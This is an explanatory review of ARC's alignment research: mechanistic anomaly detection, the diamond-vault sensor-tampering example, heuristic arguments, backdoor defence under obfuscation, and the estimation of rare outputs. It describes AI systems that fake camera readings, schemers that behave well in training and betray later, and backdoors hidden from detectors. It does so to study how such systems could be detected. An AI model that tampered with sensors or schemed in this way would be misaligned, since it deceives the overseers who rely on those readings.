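ARC had a tentative remedy that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence succeeds, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, just as in training. When a thief fakes both readings, their common cause is the thief's plan, which comes earlier. A detector could therefore trace the causes of the two readings back to the point where they first meet. If that point is the diamond's safety, the detector would accept the defence, however unusual the earlier events were. ARC put this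 idea on hold until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

### Does the ontology problem come back?

MAD can work without translating between human and machine concepts, but only if the machine's explanation fails in the same cases as the human one. Another reader doubted that it would. People explain the steady picture by saying the diamond stayed put. An explanation of the predictor's computation would instead refer to its internal structures, including one that resembles object permanence in the training cases. That structure might represent an alien concept that still applies after a theft. The picture would then have its usual explanation inside the predictor, so MAD would not flag the theft.

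ARC replied that the predictor's concepts could be arbitrarily strange. ARC's rule considers every sufficiently good explanation of the training cases and raises an alarm if even one of them fails to cover the theft. ARC asked for a concrete example of a predictor that foresees a theft, forecasts a normal picture, and has no such explanation. It could not construct one and suspected that none exists.

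A third reader called the approach unfalsifiable. If "the predictor knows about the theft" just means that some explanation separates the theft from normal cases, then a counterexample is impossible by definition. ARC disagreed, since people can often judge that a model knows a distinction without having a formal definition of knowledge. They could look for a case where the model clearly knows a distinction but no heuristic argument reflects it. They could also test a finished detector on planted triggers and tampered sensors. Both would be real tests, but the second requires a working detector, and the first is hard to carry out until someone defines a heuristic argument precisely. In 2022, nobody had derived a checkable prediction from the plan.

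### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Even if tampering always involves a different mechanism, detecting the difference might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this possibility with an example from number theory.

Fermat's primality test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. The test raises a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* to the power *n*, then divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. With *a* = 2, the number 7 passes because 2^7 = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 9 fails because 2^9 = 512 = 56 × 9 + 8.

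Every prime passes for every *a*, and almost all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. The exceptions are called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17 but passes for every *a*. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. So *a*^561 and *a* leave the same remainder after division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore by 561. A prime *p* passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is *p*, and *p* − 1 divides *p* − 1.

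Suppose people knew only Fermat's test and had introduced the concept "prime" to explain why numbers pass it. They then ask a computer for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The computer may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions predicted to produce pictures of smiling people could choose one that tampers with the camera. If the predictor worked like Fermat's test, it would be hard to tell from its computation whether the chosen action tampers with the camera or leads to real smiling people.

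A reader argued that such an AI would just lack an ability that more training would supply. ARC answered that the AI would still be dangerous, because it could predict which actions look good and keep searching until it found one.

In the case of primes, a small change to the test exposes the impostors. The Rabin–Miller test repeatedly halves the exponent. For 561 and *a* = 2:

1. 2^560 leaves remainder 1, as it would if 561 were prime.
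2. 2^280 also leaves remainder 1.
3. 2^140 leaves remainder 67.

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560 (which is equivalent to −1), so 561 is not prime. This check adds little computation, even for enormous numbers.

ARC knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no efficient test could separate them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for counterexamples. Even if a test exists, there may be no general way to find it. Mathematicians had Fermat's primality test long before the 1970s, when they used facts about numbers to find stronger ones. A detector for neural networks would have to make such discoveries automatically, for whatever the network had learned. Christiano guessed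 there was maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

If no efficient test separates tampering from success, the ELK report's methods fail too. However well training rewards honesty, gradient descent can't produce an honest reporter if no efficient program could give the honest answers. Better tools for understanding networks would not help either. ARC considered alternatives, such as making sensors so robust that faking their readings is harder than doing the task. But it disliked the prospect of the most capable AI systems all "wanting" to tamper, with only the defenders' greater physical power preventing them.

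### Safe distillation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a detailed critique after leaving. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) begins with safe distillation, a simpler problem that ARC often studied instead.

Developers have a slow model *T* that they trust, and train a faster, smarter model *U* to give the same answers. They worry that *U* is a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training only to pursue other goals later. They want a detector that runs about as fast as *U* and flags any case where *U* does something *T* would not have done. *T* defines the right answer, so it is clear what counts as an anomaly. The detector can't run *T* because that would take too long, but *U* learned to solve the same problems, so the information needed to predict *T*'s answer should be somewhere inside *U*.

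Matolcsi did not see how to find it. He understood the vague plan to be looking for parts of *U* that play the same role as parts of *T*. This would amount to ontology identification between two machines, and he thought the parts might not correspond at all. For example, *U* could be a strong chess program that judges positions by patterns it has learned, while *T* uses minimax, which searches every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching *U*'s internal values to steps in *T*'s search.

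More realistic pairs looked almost as bad to him. For example, *U* might answer in a single pass through its network while *T* reasons at length in writing, searches the web and consults people. Any explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about what the web contains. He concluded that having *T* hardly helps. This was a problem for ARC because most of its theoretical work in his time assumed a slow but reliable check like *T*.

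The chess example shows that two systems can agree without having similar internals. The information a detector needs might still be recoverable from *U* without matching any parts, but ARC had no procedure for recovering it.

### Harmless novelty and half-done tampering

Without a trusted model, unfamiliar defences are a problem again. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this battle but exclude a tampered camera.

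His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on past examples would raise some false alarms, but they expected these only in outlandish situations. He expected one whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He admitted that the disagreement might not be meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC proposed detecting tampering by exploiting its fragility. If an AI has locked the door to protect the diamond, deleting half its actions may let the robber in, but the cameras will then all show the same empty vault. If the AI has faked two camera feeds, deleting half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore have the predictor forecast the results of many partial versions of a plan, and flag the plan if any version leads to contradictory pictures.

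Matolcsi called this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he had four doubts:

- Nobody had worked out how to do it, or why heuristic arguments would help. Researchers can already delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its internal values and look for signs of deception. He supported such experiments but saw little connection between them and the rest of ARC's work.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them. He worried less about this, since an efficient search might find the revealing ones.
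- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If half of the hiring process is missing, the tampering probably doesn't happen at all, so the pictures stay coherent.
- The robber might be the one tampering. An honest AI that protects every camera would protect only some of them if half its actions were deleted, so the pictures would conflict and the detector would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

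One possible reply to the third doubt is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the fact that the hired people will tamper with the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that one would make the pictures incoherent. He added that he might have misunderstood ARC's proposal, but it is still significant that he could not reconstruct how the method was supposed to work after spending over a year on the research.

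### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi also questioned whether MAD could detect a treacherous turn. ARC had argued that honest answers in training and false answers later come from different mechanisms. But a schemer may give both kinds of answer for the same reason, to gain as much power as it can in the long run. It may even have committed small acts of sabotage during training, in which case its later betrayal would not be entirely new.

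A narrower definition of "the usual reason" might separate the two, but it would also produce more false alarms. Matolcsi accepted that some definition may avoid both problems, but he never understood why ARC believed there must be one. The same difficulty underlies his nanobot example. Any behaviour has many true explanations, some more general than others, and the trusted examples alone don't determine which should count as the usual reason.

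ARC staff conceded part of this in the comments on the first of Matolcsi's posts. One researcher listed false alarms in MAD among the objections that worried them most. The researcher thought the best case for ARC's work was that a theory of explanation good enough to apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something. They saw MAD as mainly a proof of concept, which ARC might revise, and added that Christiano still seemed to think all these problems had solutions.

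In 2026 another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, responded in more detail, suggesting that explanations could include learned facts about the outside world, such as that a calculator gives correct results, and then account for the network's own computation in full. That would partly answer the worry about models that search the web. The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one is aligned. Neither researcher explained how to tell the nanobot battle from a tampered camera.

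### Where it stood in 2026

By 2026 ARC's main plan no longer depended on MAD. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer described the new plan, in which researchers would watch a model during training, use what they learned about its structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer listed five ingredients and marked only MAD as "optional".

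Winer, who was not speaking for all of ARC, wrote that the hope sounds sensible in English but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that nobody had provided serious evidence for it. Winer could not begin to explain how MAD would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well. Outside ARC, an undated post called *MAD Agenda* aimed to propose concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

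Setting MAD aside leaves a gap in the new plan. To estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, researchers need a definition of catastrophe, and one based on what people observe will miss any catastrophe that the model hides. Winer noted that MAD could help here by distinguishing a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone hacked the cameras. He thought the most neglected part of ARC's work was choosing what to align a model to.

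Winer's essay was still the newest post on ARC's blog in November 2026, but Christiano had discussed the problem elsewhere after returning as executive director that summer. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that explanations would eventually let researchers train models on the causes of what people observe. He added that ARC had done little recent work on this because finding explanations at all would probably be the main bottleneck. He told a reader that he wanted to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. He had some thoughts about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story".

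## What has been proved or shown about heuristic arguments?

ARC's plan for anomaly detection and most of its later plans depend on a theory of heuristic arguments. Nobody has found a general theory, but ARC has proved that the approach beats random sampling in one narrow setting, estimating the average output of wide neural networks with random weights.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states the default assumption behind heuristic arguments as an estimation rule. When two quantities *X* and *Y* have no known connection, the average of their product is estimated as the product of their averages, E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*]E[*Y*]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

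For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so the rule predicts that 1/24 are divisible by both. The true share is 1/12. The rule fails because a number must be even to be divisible by either 4 or 6. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and these two properties are independent. Since half of all whole numbers are even, the corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

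Mathematicians use the same reasoning where they have no proof. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime, so the rule predicts about 100/9.2² ≈ 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. But if *x* is an odd prime then *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, leaving a net increase of about 30%, to 1.6 pairs, compared with an actual count of four.

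The probabilities in a heuristic argument allow for an estimate being wrong by chance, as this one probably is, but not for it being wrong because someone overlooked a connection. For example, the same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 if we overlook that one number in each pair must be even.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could apply this reasoning automatically. Their "heuristic estimator" takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They listed six properties that it should have:

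- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimates add up, so that the estimate for *X* + *Y* is the estimate for *X* plus the estimate for *Y*.
- It respects proofs.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It ignores the order and repetition of arguments.
- It presumes independence when no argument gives a reason not to.

Even the second property is easy to violate. Suppose an estimator always outputs the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let *A* and *B* be two quantities that are each either 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator outputs 1/2 for each of the four products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1.

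Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. If two overlooked effects cancel out, for instance, an argument that points out only one makes a good estimate worse. By early 2025 ARC had largely set aside the search for a general formal language and was concentrating on neural networks.

### Coincidences need reasons

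ARC also assumes that if the truth is too far from a heuristic estimate for chance to explain, some structure accounts for the gap, and someone could in principle point it out. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

A function that turns 20 input bits into 5 output bits has about a million possible inputs. If its outputs were random, the probability that it never produced 00000 would be about 1 in 10^14,458. But one can easily build a small circuit that never produces 00000 by fixing the last output bit at 1. The result is no longer surprising once one knows about the fixed bit.

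The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a formal version of this idea for random circuits. Roughly, it holds that whenever a circuit has a certain extremely improbable property, there is reasonably short advice that lets an efficient program distinguish that circuit from almost all random ones. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the advice could be impractical.

### From one unit to a whole network

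To see how such reasoning applies to a network, consider a single unit with two independent inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, 3 and 4, and adds the results. It then applies the ReLU function, max(*z*, 0), which replaces a negative total with zero. Its mean output follows from the weights alone:

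1. The total *z* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5.
2. If *z* is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean of max(*z*, 0) is σ/√(2π).
3. The unit's mean output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

Sampling would instead mean running the unit on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. A single output has a standard deviation of about 2.92, so the average of 100 would typically be off by 2.92/√100, or about 0.29.

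The calculation is exact for one unit, but a second layer usually requires an approximation. Suppose another unit has weights 4 and −3, which makes its output independent of the first unit's. A unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 17.0, so if it were Gaussian, the mean after ReLU would be about 1.65. But it isn't Gaussian, because it is exactly zero when both units are off, which happens a quarter of the time. The true mean is about 1.41.

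Cumulants are statistics that can describe this departure from a bell curve. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution. In the example, including the fourth cumulant of the difference lowers the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56, which is closer to the true value.

Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through a network one layer at a time. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. For the activation function (here ReLU), the method approximates the new cumulants with a series and drops the small terms. The mean is then taken from the cumulants at the last layer. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of small contributions, so the totals are nearly Gaussian and a few orders of cumulants capture most of the important information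 about them. Higher orders take a lot of computation because a layer of 256 units has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats.

### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for deciding whether a heuristic estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced one, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a mechanistic estimate based on a suitable explanation of a network should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Researchers could check this by proof or experiment, and it had an obvious use in estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

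Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take about 10^18 samples. But if the conditions can be shown to be independent from the model's structure, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10^−18.

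To state the principle, let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *c* is a context and *x* a random input. An estimator *G* receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and an error tolerance ε. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation, such that for every ε:

- **Length:** |π| ≤ O(|θ|), meaning that the explanation is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor.
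- **Running time:** *G* takes time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), about as long as running the network on 1/ε² samples.
- **Squared error:** E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))]. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling.
- **Method:** *G* is mechanistic.

The context prevents a trivial solution. If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer. A 100-bit context allows 2^100 questions, too many for an explanation of that length to list the answers.

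ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the first hundred inputs all produce 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. Unless an explanation showed why the other inputs should also produce 1, a mechanistic method would count only those hundred, giving 100/2^*n* for a network with *n*-bit inputs.

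This gap in the principle is serious because ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so the principle would be trivially true without the fourth condition. The principle is also hard to refute in general, since ARC can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. Particular cases are easier to test, because researchers can propose an algorithm and compare it with sampling.

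### Random half-spaces and random networks

In the first case ARC solved, the task is to estimate what share of points in *n*-dimensional space lie in all of *k* random half-spaces. Each half-space is the set of points *x* with *v* · *x* ≥ 0, where *v* is a random direction. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the conditions would be independent and the share would be 1/2^*k*. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the estimator has to track many small corrections.

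The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithm adds one half-space at a time. At each step it approximates the region so far with a polynomial of limited degree, and at the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC extended the method to random logical formulas and to the permanents of random matrices (a permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs). ARC later described these as relatively general methods for averages of random products. The methods do not yet cover half-spaces that a learning algorithm has chosen.

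The strongest result came in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Let *n* be the width, or number of units per layer. The weights are independent Gaussian values with variance 2/*n*, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The theorems assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a width that grows without limit:

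- The basic algorithm reaches an average squared error of O(ε²) in time O(*n*²/ε²), which matches sampling.
- If ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*², an improved algorithm takes only O(*n*/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants.

These are averages over random weights, not guarantees for every network.

The theory also predicted that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error should fall in proportion to 1/*n*^*K* as the width *n* grows. The error closely followed this prediction in ReLU networks with four hidden layers, even though the theorems do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial. The analysis also correctly predicted that the error would stop shrinking if the researchers removed two technical adjustments from the algorithm.

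Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with sampling at a width of 256. The best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The advantage was greater for rare outputs. Taking 5,695 samples can't usefully estimate probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. With the same amount of computation, the new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000.

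These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised them for real hardware. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Others had used the general technique to propagate means and variances through networks since at least 1999, and ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022. Wu and colleagues added an algorithm for any order of cumulant and analysed its error.

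Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method that works at the start might be updated after each training step. The update is harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track.

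### A contest that sampling led

ARC then invited others to improve on its algorithms in a contest it ran with the company AIcrowd. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said they could use any method, but that ARC "strongly" expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely. The total prize money exceeded $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

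Depth was the main difficulty. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. The conjectured bound therefore depends heavily on the ratio of layers to width, which varied between rounds.

| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width |
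|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer experiments by Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledged that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

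*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by an entrant, reports that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of 4 layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. The survey attributes both problems to small errors in the estimated means that accumulated from layer to layer. It covers only part of the field because many entrants with good scores did not publish their methods.

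The successful published entries improved on plain sampling. skye_nygaard's entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set of directions. Its public score was 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference. Other entries used the weights to predict which units would almost always be on or off, and saved their computation for the rest. In these entries, knowledge of a network's structure usefully supplemented sampling but did not replace it.

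Cumulant methods also improved during Phase 1. In an August update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that one team reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. The result was still about eight times worse than structured sampling on the same networks.

These are Phase 1 scores from public test networks, and the organisers planned a separate evaluation on unseen ones. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and one entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation, because many people with a financial incentive tried to beat sampling on deep networks and the methods that did best were still forms of sampling. The results don't contradict the theorem, which applies when the depth is fixed and the width is large enough, and they don't rule out that a mechanistic method could win.

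### Backdoors and the case for watching training

For a trained network, the matching sampling principle requires an explanation, and someone has to find it. Examining the finished weights may not be enough. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from some class, such as all small decision trees, and a distribution of inputs.
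2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if ε is small enough compared with the flexibility of the class. If an algorithm can learn the class efficiently from examples, there is also an efficient defence. The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples and checks whether the copy agrees with the original on the suspicious input. The random examples will probably miss the backdoor. The defender makes the test reliable by repeating it and taking a majority vote.

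Sometimes a defender can do better by examining the function's structure. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than 0.1% of them to leaves 20 or more checks deep. When *f* and *f*\* differ on very few inputs, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. A random trigger is unlikely to reach one in the original tree, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a deep leaf. Flagging an input takes no longer than running the tree once.

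Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can use an obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit so that it behaves the same but reveals almost nothing about how it was built. An efficient defender then does barely better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

ARC's 2026 plan begins with watching a model during training because of obfuscation. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, analysing the weights after training would fail in the worst case. However, the theorem is about a deliberate attacker and doesn't show that gradient descent ever produces such obfuscation.

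No one knows how best to record the structure that training adds, either. Winer's best guess was some kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the game-playing network AlphaZero, but it would take a very long time to run. A series of longer but faster programs might describe the network's structure more usefully. ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and Winer wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

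### Is this the right foundation?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has a background in mathematics and spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, questioned whether independence assumptions should be so central. In its 2024 overview, ARC presented heuristic explanations as the basis for nearly everything it hoped to do. Vaintrob thought they were worth studying but saw no evidence that they were the natural way to explain neural networks. For instance, ARC could not say what independence assumption would describe how an image model represents the random texture of a cat's fur. Vaintrob compared ARC's confidence to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata will lead to a theory of all physics.

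An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far and agreed that ARC had focused too much on one specific kind of explanation. The researcher still defended looking for a mathematical notion of explanation, and said ARC's work had been moving towards less specific versions of the idea.

Vaintrob had a deeper objection to combining logic and statistics in one formal system, which was that the twin-prime argument seemed to involve both only by accident. Vaintrob withdrew this objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The no-coincidence principle had given a reason to combine them, since explaining why a circuit behaves improbably may require proving facts about some parts of it and treating other parts as random. Vaintrob became more optimistic about ARC's research, but still thought it lacked sufficiently exciting results and expected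 the most ambitious versions to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour.

Matolcsi raised a different problem in his first post about ARC's plans. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves American political history, but no explanation of the network can include that history, so the pattern has to be treated as a brute fact. If "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be treated as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first but not the second.

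ARC had hoped that a scoring rule for explanations would determine which facts to explain further. Matolcsi doubted that such a rule could exist. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the rule rewards deeper explanations, the search might use up its computing budget deriving Newton's theory before it finds anything relevant to deception, but if the rule doesn't reward them, the deception might go unexplained.

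An ARC researcher first suggested that a theory of explanation could avoid the problem, but later conceded that any realistic use would have to address it because the models of concern learn from real data. The researcher still expected the problem to be easier once ARC had a clear notion of explanation.

In the 2026 reply, the researcher who had returned to ARC took a stricter position. An explanation may accept brute facts only about where the data come from, and ARC prefers the simplest such facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes little information to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation need not cover unimportant details, because the estimator can handle them by using more computing time.

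This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it is only a plan. The researcher called the new position bolder and easier to falsify, and said that ARC could test its treatment of real data fairly soon after explaining networks in purely computational settings. ARC has not yet reached that stage, and its findings about partly trained networks come from separate experiments.

The researcher's example also shows how far this work is from ontology identification. ARC should eventually be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. A programmer can write that question down exactly because the rules of chess define "queen" and "win", but no such rules define "the diamond is still in the vault". ARC expects its explanations to be as long as the networks they describe and possibly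 just as incomprehensible to people, so even a complete explanation would not reveal which part of a predictor represents the diamond.

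## Have heuristic arguments predicted the behaviour of trained networks?

ARC has used heuristic reasoning to estimate the behaviour of a few small trained networks, with mixed results. In its largest test, ARC estimated the probability of rare outputs from language models of up to four layers. A method based on the presumption of independence did worse than methods that search for inputs producing those outputs. ARC reports matching random sampling by analysing the weights only for trained networks with at most 32 parameters, and at that size the match was rough.

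### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in samples. They used three transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. All three were trained on web text and computer code to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word.

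The researchers wrote eight recipes for random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbles of English words. Each recipe chose every token independently. For each recipe and model, they chose as many as 256 target tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, which made almost 6,000 test cases. They found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe, but allowed the estimation methods only about 65,000 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

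Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. An input 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. The simpler method used gradients to choose which tokens to make more common at each position. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination.

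The method closest to a heuristic argument was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs and record its internal values just before the output.
2. Choose a direction in the space of these values that leads towards the target token.
3. Split each record into two uncorrelated parts, *a* along that direction and *b* for everything else.
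4. Treat the parts as independent, so that any *a* can go with any *b*. This gives about 4.3 billion combinations.
5. Calculate the share of combinations that would produce the target. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check every pair.

In an invented example, three inputs give (*a*, *b*) values of (1, 4), (2, 0) and (5, 1), and the model outputs the target when *a* + *b* exceeds 8. None of the three inputs produces the target. But pairing each value of *a* with each value of *b* gives nine combinations, and one of them, 5 + 4, exceeds 8, so the estimate is 1/9. This estimate is too high if large values of *a* never occur with large values of *b* in the real network.

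A fourth method, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The last entry was the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with the Itakura–Saito loss, *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The loss is infinite when *q* is zero, and several methods often returned zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of all tokens except the one being scored.

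| Method (average loss, lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on average at every size. QLD still beat the constant guess, but its improvement over that guess fell from 71% of the best method's on the one-layer model to 53% on the two-layer model and 40% on the four-layer model. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect QLD to catch up on larger models.

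QLD seems to do worse than importance sampling because of its independence assumption, not a shortage of data. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved for a while and then levelled off, but were still worse than those from importance sampling.

QLD was also only loosely derived from ARC's theory. Hilton said in his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) that the method looked "a little bit ad hoc". The researchers had first modelled the scores as Gaussian, but this described the extremes poorly, and they found that most of the benefit came from splitting the values into two parts. QLD also ignores everything before the network's last hidden layer. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a fuller analysis of the weights would work.

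Hilton said in summary that black-box methods, which mainly run the model on inputs, were "kind of in the lead". He acknowledged that the label "black-box" is somewhat arbitrary, since importance sampling also uses gradients. He said ARC had not shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers. ARC had gone back to random networks because trained networks contain a lot of structure that an estimator has to find.

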